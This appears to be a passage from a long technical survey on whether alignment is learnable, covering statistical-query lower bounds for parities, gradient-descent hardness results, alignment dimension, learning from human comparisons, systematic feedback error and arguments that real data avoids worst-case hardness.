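In practice, the answers contain two kinds of error. The program averages over a batch of b examples instead of the whole distribution, which gives an error of about 1/√b. It also stores the result with limited precision, which *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) models by rounding each gradient entry to a multiple of some ρ. If 1/√b is well below ρ, the rounded gradient is a valid answer to a query about the whole distribution. More exactly, for a network with p parameters trained for T steps, if b·ρ² exceeds a constant times log(T·p/δ), an SQ learner with T·p queries of tolerance ρ/8 can match the trained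 network's error to within δ. The same holds for full-batch training, which uses the entire training set at every step, if the training set is large enough for the precision.

Abbe and colleagues also prove the converse, that gradient descent on a suitable network can carry out any SQ algorithm. The two kinds of learning are therefore equally powerful when batches are large and precision is coarse, so any limit on SQ learners then also applies to gradient descent.

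### Why parities defeat averages

A parity is a rule whose output depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the n input bits is odd. There are 2^n such subsets, and n bits are enough to describe one. If the inputs are uniformly random and the two possible outputs are +1 and −1, the correlation of two rules is the average product of their outputs, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

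Any two different parities have correlation 0. Their product is the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets, and a random input has an odd number of 1s among those bits exactly half the time.

The SQ dimension of a class is the largest d for which the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. Parities have SQ dimension 2^n. Their VC dimension is only n, so a learner needs few examples, but the following argument shows that it needs a very large number of queries.

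Any query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = [ q(x, 1) + q(x, −1) ] / 2 + y · [ q(x, 1) − q(x, −1) ] / 2.

The first part does not depend on the label, so its average is the same for every parity and gives no information about which subset is correct. The average of the second part is the correlation between the target and a function h with values between −1 and 1.

Because the 2^n parities are uncorrelated, we can treat them as perpendicular unit vectors and h as a vector of length at most 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of h's correlations with the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with h of size τ or more. If the target is any other parity, the oracle may report the correlation as zero. Each such answer rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

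For n = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 parities. At τ = 10^−6, each query rules out at most 10^12 of them, so a learner needs roughly 10^18 queries. After 10^15 queries, it would have ruled out less than 0.1% of the parities. No single policy could match most of the remaining parities on even 51% of inputs, because that would require a correlation of 0.02 with each, and a policy can have that much correlation with at most 2,500 parities.

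A network with a trillion weights trained for a million steps would also use 10^18 queries, so at n = 100 the query count alone does not put the problem out of reach of the largest training runs. At n = 200 and the same tolerance, the number of queries required rises to about 10^48.

### The same problem by algebra

Gaussian elimination solves the 100-bit problem quickly. Let s_i be 1 if bit i is in the hidden subset and 0 if not. Each clean example then gives an equation in s_1, …, s_n, with sums taken modulo 2 (0 if even, 1 if odd). With three bits, the input 110 with label "odd" gives s_1 + s_2 = 1. The input 011, also "odd", gives s_2 + s_3 = 1, and the input 010 with label "even" gives s_2 = 0. Substituting s_2 = 0 into the first two equations gives s_1 = 1 and s_3 = 1, so the hidden subset is the first and third bits.

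For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million elementary steps. Elimination adds individual equations together exactly, which a learner with only approximate averages cannot do.

Parities are a different kind of obstacle from ciphers because an efficient learner for them exists, although gradient descent in its SQ form isn't one. The bound is also proved without any unproven assumption, so the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 could not have weakened it.

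Some more familiar classes are also hard because they contain many parities. Reyzin shows that a decision tree with n − 1 nodes can compute a parity on log n of its attributes. There are so many ways to choose those attributes that the SQ dimension of small decision trees grows faster than any polynomial. The same is true of small DNF formulas, while for finite automata the SQ dimension is exponential. Vardi and others proved lower bounds for these classes under cryptographic assumptions, but the hardness for SQ learners requires no assumption.

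### What label noise changes

Gaussian elimination treats every equation as correct, so a single wrong label usually makes the answer wrong. One remedy is to pick 100 examples at random, solve them, test the solution on other data, and try again if it fails. If annotators get 27% of labels wrong, the rate of disagreement the Bradley-Terry model predicts for replies one point apart, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 5 × 10^13. That many attempts would take a lot of computation but is conceivable. For 1,000 bits, which take 1,000 examples, the chance is below 1 in 10^136.

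Better algorithms exist. The best general one that Reyzin describes, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003, takes time 2^O(n/log n). Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) makes the usual assumption that, at a fixed noise rate below one half, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden subset with constant probability once n is large.

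Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, notes that the security of encryption schemes such as HQC and Classic McEliece also depends on this problem being hard, and that the best classical attacks take exponential time at the sizes of interest. Shiu tries a quantum attack, which seems unlikely to recover the hidden subset directly but can generate more noisy examples.

*Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) gives an attack that applies to much cleaner labels, with noise rates of about (log n)²/n, and requires the attacker to first spend a very long time analysing the inputs. That rate shrinks towards zero as n grows, and there is no reason to expect human disagreement to do the same.

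Noise therefore makes little difference to gradient descent, which could not learn large parities from averages anyway. It matters because a developer with clean labels could in principle switch to a better algorithm, while nobody knows of a fast one that works with noisy labels.

### What such a rule of conduct would look like

For alignment, the bound concerns rules of conduct that depend on an exact combination of many features, where no partial combination is informative. Suppose each request has 100 yes-or-no attributes, and an assistant should answer exactly when an odd number of a particular 50 are present. A policy that has identified 49 of the 50 is still right only half the time, the same as a policy that has identified none. The loss does not fall as the policy gets closer to the rule, so the gradient gives no useful direction for training.

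By contrast, a rule might tell the assistant to answer when most of 51 particular attributes are present. If the attributes are independent and each is present half the time, the presence of any one of them matches the right verdict on about 56% of requests. A learner can detect this from a few thousand examples, and can gather such partial evidence one attribute at a time.

Human standards look much more like the second rule. Their exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions, are reversals, but the plain rule can still give training a good start. If an exception applies to 10% of requests, the plain rule is right on the other 90%. With five independent reversals of this kind, it would still be right about two thirds of the time. It would take dozens to make the plain rule right only close to half the time, and it is hard to think of a moral or legal rule with that many.

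The bound also depends on what feedback the learner gets. The problem would be easy if each example showed the running parity after every bit. The argument also doesn't apply to rules that a learner can pick up one feature at a time.

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that replacing random bits, an odd model of real inputs, with smoother data need not make learning easier. The paper studies targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. Even when the inputs follow a bell curve, the gradient carries almost no information about those weights unless training is already very close to the answer. This happens for essentially the same reason as with parities, which is that a function that oscillates quickly has almost no correlation with most other functions.

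Shamir also considers the reverse case, in which the target is a simple, shallow network and the inputs may follow any distribution. He assumes that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn, and proves that for each such target, any polynomial-time algorithm whose behaviour does not depend on the coordinate system fails on some distribution. That distribution may differ from one algorithm to another. Gradient descent does not depend on the coordinate system if the developer first whitens the data, which is a common way to standardise it. An explanation of why training works in practice therefore has to involve both the data and the target.

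### How small batches escape the bound

Gradient descent with finer precision is not a statistical query (SQ) method. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the gradient precision ρ is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any learner that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination. For a batch of 1,000 examples, 13 bits of precision are enough.

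Their proof uses the fact that the average of a yes-or-no quantity over b examples is always a multiple of 1/b. If the error is less than half of that, rounding gives the exact count. The learner can then extract a complete example as follows:

1. Count how many examples in the batch start with 1 and how many with 0, and choose a first bit at random in proportion to the counts.
2. Draw a new batch and count how many examples match the bits chosen so far. If several match, choose the next bit in the same way, and if none do, draw another batch.
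3. When exactly one example matches, read off its remaining bits, because each further count is now 0 or 1.

The result is a genuine random example with its label. By the paper's formula, about 11 million rounds of these queries yield the 110 examples for the 100-bit parity, with at most a 1% chance of failure. The SQ bound required 10^18 queries.

At a coarser precision of ρ = 0.01, this escape requires batches of at most 12 examples. The equivalence with SQ learning requires batches larger than 10,000 times a logarithmic factor and a constant. Neither result covers the batch sizes in between, which much ordinary training could use.

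The theorem also relies on a very unusual network. Abbe and colleagues design its weights so that the gradients contain the counts, and build the imitated algorithm into the network as a circuit. Nobody trains language models like this. The theorem rules out the blanket claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn them.

### One fixed target

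Even for coarse gradients, the SQ bound has two gaps. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that it assumes an oracle whose errors can be adversarial, whereas errors in real training come from sampling and rounding. The bound also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which may depend on the algorithm. It does not explain why standard training fails on a particular parity, such as the one that uses all the input bits. This second gap matters for alignment because developers have one standard to teach and don't need a method that would also work for 2^n others.

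The first gap is partly closed. Ke Yang studied an "honest" oracle that draws a fresh sample for each query and reports the query's exact average over that sample. Reyzin reports that the total number of examples a learner needs is still at least proportional to the SQ dimension. A gradient differs from this oracle because it averages many quantities over the same batch, and the extraction method exploits this difference.

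No hardness result about a single target can cover every algorithm, because one algorithm outputs that target without looking at the data. Shoshani and Shamir therefore study a standard network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The weights start at random values, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected loss, with a little random noise added to each step. A network with k + 1 hidden units can compute any parity on k bits perfectly.

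The training objective is 0 for a network that has learned nothing and −1 for one that computes the parity. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for a parity on k bits, with k large, the objective almost certainly ends within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the number of steps is exponential in k. With a parity on 2,500 bits, a network with 3,000 hidden units, noise of unit variance and a million steps, the final value is within 10^−60 of 0, except with a probability below 10^−54 for step sizes up to 1.

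The proof begins with the gradient of a single hidden unit, which depends on the correlation between the parity and whether an input switches the unit on. For a unit with random weights, the average square of this correlation is less than 6·e^(−k/4), so at k = 100 its typical size is below 10^−5. Some weights give a much larger gradient, such as equal weights on exactly the relevant bits, but they are rare. Almost everywhere else, the added noise is far larger than the gradient, so the weights follow a random walk. They are very unlikely to reach one of the rare regions with a large gradient in a feasible number of steps.

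The constants in this theorem are loose, so for a parity on 100 bits it guarantees nothing after about 250 steps, although Shoshani and Shamir note that training already fails in experiments at moderate sizes. Their main result uses a simplified loss, and they extend it to the usual squared loss only for a single unit. The result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from sampled examples. Abbe and Boix-Adsera had earlier shown that a network with specially shaped units and whole-number starting weights can make some progress on parities, so the choice of network matters. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad class of networks.

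### Flat regions instead of traps

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that targets can be hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima, which are points where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Getting stuck in such a minimum is a common explanation for failed training.

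In a tree tensor network, each node takes a list of numbers from each of its children and combines them by multiplication and addition, so its output is linear in each input separately. A node can act as a logic gate such as "and" or "exclusive or", and the whole tree can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. Parity is one such formula, built from "exclusive or" gates. These networks are quick to evaluate, but because they can compute parities, full-batch gradient descent in its SQ form cannot learn them all in polynomially many steps.

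Furman and colleagues nevertheless prove that every local minimum is a perfect solution if it is also minimum-norm, meaning that no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitesimally small steps, it stays at such points. Even without the minimum-norm condition, some path leads from any imperfect solution to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the target exactly, and it concerns the loss over all inputs, not over a finite sample. They verified the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

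This weakens an optimistic argument about alignment. Proof that the training loss for an aligned policy has no bad local minima would not show that training could find the policy in a reasonable time.

Training can instead slow down near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. In these networks, any point with zero gradient is either a perfect solution or a point where the network uses only part of its capacity. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry in every node equals one half, so that the network gives both verdicts equal weight on every input. Near an ordinary saddle, a move of size r can lower the loss by an amount proportional to r², but near this one it can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so at r = 0.1 the factor is 10^−33 instead of 10^−2,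 if the bound holds that far from the saddle.

If gradient descent came close to this point, it could stay there for an extremely long time, and a developer who saw only the loss curve might conclude that training had finished. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from a typical start goes near the saddle, and they analyse only the parity in this detail. They conjecture that other hard targets produce flat saddles similarly.

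## The view that feedback, more than computation, is the limit

The lower bounds for ciphers and parities hold even when every label is correct, so the difficulty there is entirely in the search. The opposite view assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and that the difficulty is in the feedback, which may fit a wrong standard just as well as the right one. How serious this problem is depends on how much a learner must know about a standard to act on it, which can be surprisingly little.

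### When labelled replies are enough

Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that leaves the base model unchanged and only selects among its replies. The base model writes k replies to each prompt, and each reply is acceptable with probability at least γ. The learner trains on m prompts, each with k replies labeled acceptable or not. It must then select an acceptable reply to a new prompt with probability at least 1 − ε.

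The VC dimension of the class of possible standards doesn't determine whether this can work. Suppose every prompt has two possible replies. The cautious reply is always acceptable, while the bold reply is acceptable on some prompts and not on others, with no pattern. With infinitely many prompts, the VC dimension is infinite, and no finite sample lets the learner predict where the bold reply is acceptable. But the learner can choose acceptable replies without any training data. It picks the cautious reply if that is among the k replies the base model produces. If all k are bold, it picks the bold reply, which is acceptable as long as at least one of the k replies is. That is almost certain when k is large enough.

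The alignment dimension counts only the uncertainty that affects such choices. A class of standards shatters d pairs of replies, each pair answering a single prompt, if for every way of picking a winner from each pair, some standard in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some d pairs. In the example it is 0, because no standard rejects the cautious reply. If there is one unknown prompt on which the cautious reply may be wrong and the bold one right, the dimension is 1. With up to 20 such prompts, it is 20.

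Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of standards is learnable in this sense if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Learning fails when the dimension is infinite because there can be arbitrarily many shattered pairs. Suppose a coin toss decides the winner of each pair. The training data can include replies from at most m·k pairs. If there are at least 4mk² pairs in total, then with probability at least 3/4 every reply to a new prompt comes from a pair the learner has never seen. In that case, the learner's choice is wrong half the time.

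### A comparator and a tournament

When the alignment dimension is finite, the learner first trains a comparator, which takes a prompt and two replies and predicts which reply is acceptable when exactly one is. The learner uses one random pair of replies from each training prompt and discards pairs in which both or neither are acceptable. The alignment dimension equals the VC dimension of this comparison task, so a finite number of examples is enough.

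For a new prompt, the learner compares every pair among the k replies and selects a reply with the most wins. Suppose that B < k of the replies are unacceptable and that the comparator is right about every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply. Each acceptable reply then has at least B wins, while an unacceptable reply can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable ones. The selected reply is therefore acceptable, however the comparator ranks two acceptable replies or two unacceptable ones.

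The number of replies, k, must be at least ln(2/ε)/γ, where γ is the probability that the base model gives an acceptable reply. If γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that means 27 replies, or 351 pairs. For the whole tournament to be correct, the comparator can err on a mixed pair only about once in 70,000 random pairs. The number of training prompts grows roughly as k²d/ε, which for d = 20 is about 1.5 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

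Developers more often learn a reward model first and then select the reply it scores highest. Hanneke and colleagues show a case where this fails if the reward model only labels replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Each prompt has a list of replies ordered from most to least cautious, and every reply up to some unknown point on the list is acceptable. Selecting the most cautious available reply works whenever at least one available reply is acceptable. But if the base model offers only the last acceptable reply and the first unacceptable one, a reward model fixed in advance is wrong about at least half of such replies on average. It is not known whether numerical scores would always avoid the problem.

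The theorem bounds the amount of data needed, but not the running time. The standard built from a cipher with a 128-bit key has one version for each of the 2^128 keys. Shattering d pairs takes at least 2^d different standards, so the cipher standard's alignment dimension is at most 128. A standard that accepts reply A or B according to an unknown parity of 128 bits has an alignment dimension of exactly 128. Both are therefore learnable in the theorem's sense from a similar number of labels, but only the parity has a known efficient learner.

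By the same counting, any class of standards with N-bit descriptions has dimension at most N. Clean labels therefore identify a good selection rule when the standard is compact, so the argument that feedback is the tighter limit has to rest on what real feedback lacks. The theorem assumes that the true standard belongs to the class and that every label is correct. It also uses labels for individual replies, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when people only say which of two replies they prefer.

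### Comparisons in place of scores

A comparison seems to carry less information than a score, because anyone who knows the scores can work out the comparison. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that this often makes learning only slightly harder. Its method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, and the people who compare the algorithm's behaviour.

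When the algorithm asks for the reward of some trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, the interface does the following:

1. It looks at all the reward functions that still fit the earlier comparisons. If they nearly agree on how much better this trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory, it returns that difference as the reward.
2. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the two trajectories many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in score.
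3. It returns this difference and discards the reward functions that fit the enlarged record badly.

If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward functions are and how accurate the answer must be, not on how long the algorithm trains. The procedure is also computationally efficient when the environment has few states and actions. For a rich class of reward functions, checking whether the functions not yet ruled out agree may itself be a hard search problem.

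Converting wins to scores requires a known relationship between the two, such as the Bradley-Terry model, that is not too flat. The number of comparisons needed grows as one over the square of the relationship's smallest slope. Under Bradley-Terry, this factor is about 26 if scores never differ by more than 1 point. If they can differ by 10 points, it is about 485 million, because people then choose the better trajectory almost every time and the share of wins barely depends on how much better it is.

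Perfectly consistent annotators are therefore worse than noisy ones for finding the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the better option, comparisons may not determine the best policy. Suppose one policy always gives a middling reply, while another gives an excellent reply half the time and a bad one the other half. If an excellent reply scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, the second policy averages 0.5. The first policy is better if a middling reply scores 0.6 and worse if it scores 0.4, but people rank the three replies the same way in both cases. Comparisons can also fail to determine the best policy when the relationship between scores and choices is unknown, even if there are only two possibilities.

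These failures arise when the standard depends on how good each reply is, but not when a policy only has to avoid unacceptable replies and people can label them. When they do arise, one answer is to ask people for a different kind of information, such as a rating on a fixed scale or a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores can reproduce such circular preferences. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy, usually randomized, that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, the winner picks A, B and C with equal probability. Finding it is like solving a two-player game in which each player proposes behaviour and tries to win the comparison. When people judge only the final state, two copies of a standard learning algorithm can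 find an approximate winner by competing against each other.

### Feedback that is wrong in the same places

Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, or approving a program because its bug takes an hour to find. A simple argument about two possible worlds shows the effect of these mistakes.

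Suppose two standards disagree on a fraction α of prompts, where the first accepts only reply A and the second accepts only reply B. The first standard is correct in the honest world, and the second is correct in the misled world. In both worlds, annotators choose A on these prompts with probability 1/2 + η. The two worlds are the same on all other prompts.

The records of comparisons then have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learner cannot work out which world it is in, however much data or computation it has. A policy that follows the feedback is right on the disputed prompts in the honest world and wrong on all of them in the misled one. A policy that tosses a coin on those prompts and is otherwise perfect has a disapproval of α/2 in both worlds, which is the lowest any policy can guarantee.

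A calibration oracle, which identifies where the feedback is unreliable, removes the obstacle by letting the learner reverse the majority's choice there. The learner then needs on the order of 1/(αη²) comparisons. With α = 1% and η = 0.1, about 230 comparisons on the disputed prompts identify the majority choice with 99% confidence. If the learner draws prompts at random instead of choosing them, it needs about 23,000 comparisons to collect those 230.

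A bias that only weakens the feedback does far less damage. If annotators in the misled world chose the right reply, B, with probability 1/2 + η, the records would differ between the two worlds. The chance of confusing the worlds after n random comparisons would fall roughly as exp(−2nαη²). The number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially in 1/α and 1/η, so weak feedback alone does not require exponentially many. The worlds are indistinguishable only if the errors match the feedback that honest annotators would give under another standard.

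The argument assumes that people err systematically and that nobody knows where. The first assumption is hard to doubt, since people who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer must judge it by something else. The second is easier to challenge, because a developer could ask experts to recheck 1,000 random prompts, which would turn up about ten disputed ones if α = 1%. This would help only if the experts were right where the annotators were wrong and the learner could recognise other affected prompts from those ten. The remedy fails for work that no available expert can judge, so systematic error is probably the strongest reason to regard feedback as the limit.

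### How much one person can convey

Even unbiased feedback may contain too little information. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a two-stage communication channel. What the person wants becomes an internal judgement, and the judgement becomes visible feedback. The stage with the smaller capacity limits how much information the whole channel can pass on.

Suppose a person wants one of M equally likely things, and the learner must choose an action after seeing the feedback. The right action for each thing has a loss of at most ε, and any action that belongs to another has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If the channel passes on at most C bits, a standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, gives

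average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · ( 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M ),

whenever the right-hand side is positive. If M = 1,024, ε = 0, Δ = 1 and the feedback is a single yes or no, then C is at most 1 bit and the average loss is at least 0.8. To bring the loss down to 5%, the channel would need at least 8.5 bits. For about a million possibilities it would need 18.

The formula does not include the size of the data set, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get past the limit. This conclusion assumes that each target is new and that the learner sees it through one use of the channel. If many labels reflect the same standard, their information can add up. If each one-bit label contributes a full bit of new information, the lower bound falls to zero after nine labels with 1,024 candidates, and after 7,999 labels for a standard with an 8,000-bit description.

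So the bound has little bearing on learning a fixed standard from a large annotation project. It applies better when a user wants something particular in one conversation and types a few words. Even then, the proof assumes that the context gives no hint about which of the M things the user wants. But an assistant can get a good deal of information from an open document and from what people usually ask about such documents, without the user typing it.

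Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound on the loss, which is the training loss plus a penalty. The same channel capacity limits part of that penalty, but the limit on the penalty's main term grows in proportion to the number of examples, which cancels the benefit of having more of them. For a one-bit channel, the penalty could stay near 0.59 however large the data set became. The two bounds thus leave a wide range of possible performance, and the upper bound doesn't show that alignment gets close to the lower one.

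### Agreement among many people on many tasks

Alignment may also require many people and AI systems to agree on many questions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models this with N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages about M tasks. Each task has a score for each of D possible states of the world. The agents have different information and initial beliefs. They succeed when, with high probability, every pair of agents agrees to within ε on the expected score for every task.

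This is agreement, which is not the same as being right. Agents who share a false belief can meet the criterion immediately. Still, communication is a reasonable thing to measure if an AI system has to learn from people what they think, and the agents in the main lower bound are ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. For some tasks and beliefs, Nayebi proves, any method of communication needs a number of bits of order

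M · N² · log(1/ε).

In the hard case, the agents have private random inputs. The full proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) counts the bits that each pair of agents must exchange about each task, so the factor N² comes from requiring every pair to agree. If the AI systems had to agree only with one person and not with each other, there would be N − 1 pairs.

The factor M comes from tasks whose answers have nothing in common. Nayebi takes it to mean that encoding all human values is intractable, because the number of tasks could be exponential, with a separate objective for every state of the world. Human standards probably overlap across tasks. Someone who objects to lying in one setting usually objects to it in many others, so what a learner finds out about one task helps with the rest. A compact standard takes only as many bits to transmit as its description,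 however many tasks it covers, although people can't write their standards down in that form.

The bound is also small unless M or N is very large. With 1,000 tasks, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring the constant. One developer could collect that much annotation data.

A stronger result brings in the number of states. Let ν measure how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. For a certain class of methods, the number of bits grows at least as

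M · N² · ( D·ν + log(1/ε) ).

If 100 yes-or-no attributes describe a state, D is about 10^30, and agreement is infeasible unless the agents' beliefs are nearly identical. But this limit applies only to methods that meet two conditions. The agents must first reconcile their beliefs through a particular set of equations, and each bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states by no more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers the second condition mild, since people usually revise their beliefs gradually. Still, it excludes any message that rules out a possibility completely, such as "I would never accept that", which can settle a vast number of states at once.

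For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives a method whose running time is exponential in D. Even with two agents, one task, shared initial beliefs and very loose tolerances, the formula gives roughly 10^(10^13) steps. This is an upper bound for one method, so a faster one may exist. A separate lower bound covers all methods that, like this one, have agents estimate each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ by as little as ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to discover it. For example, a disagreement that shows up once in a million samples takes about a million samples to find. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous.

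### Many requirements in place of one objective

Nayebi's remedy is to agree on a small set of objectives. In Aligned-PAC, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest nearly the opposite. People would write down many specific requirements, because this is easier than expressing everything they want in one objective. The question is then whether a policy that meets some of the requirements also meets the others.

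Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of inputs on which to measure it, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. The requirements come from a distribution T, and the aim is to find a policy with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn from T.

The paper uses self-driving cars to show why the thresholds help. A car that imitates human drivers might improve its average score by predicting their exact position on wide, empty roads, while becoming worse at avoiding rare obstacles. A separate requirement can cover collisions on a distribution of hazardous situations. Once the car imitates people well enough, further improvement on empty roads doesn't count and can't make up for hitting an obstacle.

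To validate a finished policy, a developer compares its performance on the training requirements with its performance on fresh ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure performance by the average squared amount by which the policy exceeds the thresholds. They show that estimating the difference to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements, and that no method can do better in general. At ε = δ = 0.01, their simplest method uses about 480,000 fresh requirements and 96 million examples. A refined method, which makes many rough measurements and a few precise ones, reduces the number of examples to order 1/ε² but still needs on the order of 1/ε² requirements.

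Certifying that a policy rarely fails badly takes much less feedback. The developer draws fresh requirements, tests the policy on a few examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes every test. With 922 requirements and 35 examples of each, a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements has at most a 1% chance of passing. This test may reject a good policy that is close to some thresholds. It also counts a requirement as satisfied if the average loss is low enough, even if the policy fails on a few inputs.

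These figures illustrate the view that feedback is the limit. People could plausibly write a thousand independent requirements, but half a million is plausible only if an AI system writes most of them. The generated requirements would be only as good as the system's understanding of what people want.

For training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose proxy-boosting, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to minimise a weighted average of the losses for all the training requirements.
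2. Test it on fresh examples of each requirement.
3. Increase the weight of the requirements on which it did badly relative to their thresholds, and train again.

The final system picks one of the trained policies at random each time it acts. The guarantee assumes that a single policy in the class satisfies every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training gets close enough to the best weighted average the class allows. If ρ is that margin minus the training error, then 32·ln((n+1)/δ)/ρ² rounds are enough for the final system to satisfy all n training requirements with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 requirements, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 37,000 rounds, each of which trains a policy. With ρ = 0.5, about 1,500 rounds are enough.

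The computational difficulty lies entirely in the assumption about training. Suppose the only requirement is that the policy disagree with a cipher on at most 40% of prompts. The policy that uses the key disagrees on none, so it meets the requirement with a margin of 0.4. A training procedure that met the paper's condition would have to return a policy that disagrees on fewer than 40% of prompts, which would break the cipher. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state the condition as an assumption about the learning procedure and don't claim that gradient descent always satisfies it.

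Proxy-boosting also guarantees nothing about requirements outside the training set. If the policy class is small, with one-kilobyte descriptions, and the learner can measure each loss exactly, the counting argument for clean examples also applies to requirements. With about 555,000 training requirements, any policy that satisfies them all would also satisfy 99% of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention that elementary bounds of this kind exist and leave open how to get useful ones for large neural networks.

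All of these guarantees are relative to T. A requirement that nobody would think of writing has no probability under T, so a policy can violate it and pass every test. If the people who write the requirements share a blind spot, this systematic error of judgement affects both the training requirements and the fresh ones, so comparing the two won't reveal it.

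## The view that real training data avoids the hard cases

Lower bounds on learning assume that an adversary chooses the standard, the prompts or both. Optimists about learnable alignment accept these theorems but deny that they describe the problems developers face, because the standards developers want to teach are not designed to defeat a learner.

### An argument that proves too much

The optimists' best argument is that the same theorems also rule out learning that already works in practice. Gradient descent in its statistical query form cannot efficiently learn a class that contains all parities, and Furman and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks of modest width form such a class. Yet developers routinely use gradient descent to train networks that write fluent text in dozens of languages. The targets those networks learn must therefore have some structure that the hard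 cases lack.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) applies this argument to a specific proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. In its formal problem, a learner draws pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D and must find a short program whose behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than a random choice would be. The proof shows that a learner that could do this could also decide whether some small program predicts a set of labels perfectly or every small program does barely better than chance, a problem already known to be hard.

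Guerzhoy objects that no step of the proof uses the fact that D describes people. If D were a collection of labelled photographs, the same steps would imply that image classification is intractable, although networks have done it well since 2012. They would even imply that a learner cannot separate bright images from dark ones, which only requires averaging the pixels. The proof establishes only that every efficient learner fails on some distribution, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a distribution. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general problem is NP-complete, when the puzzle may belong to an easy special case.

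The objection works well against anyone who infers from the cipher standard that human standards are infeasible to learn. It does not refute the weaker claim that a compact aligned policy and truthful feedback do not guarantee efficient learning, because a single counterexample is enough to establish that claim.

A pessimist might reply that some human behaviour is bound to be hard to learn, because people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and that a record of their working could make the learning problem easier. Without that record, the problem may be hard but uninteresting, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad.

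Several other works infer from the success of neural networks that real data has structure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that real data must be far from generic, because networks efficiently learn tasks with very many input dimensions. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), real data fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a task that is unlearnable in the worst case can be learnable in practice. It also cites measurements in which text contained far more learnable structure than images at a similar computing budget. Over 99% of the information in the images was pixel detail that no observer with limited time could predict. *Position* (2025) studies functions built from small parts that each depend on few inputs. Such functions can still be cryptographically hard to learn, but the paper takes the success of deep networks as a sign that real problems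 have further structure.

This reasoning is circular if "the right structure" just means whatever networks turn out to learn. To predict anything about alignment, optimists have to describe the structure so that someone could check for it before training.

### What success at prediction leaves open

The record of language models shows that the next word in ordinary text is largely learnable. Models also do well on tasks that can be checked mechanically, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This success may not carry over to learning what humans approve of, for two reasons.

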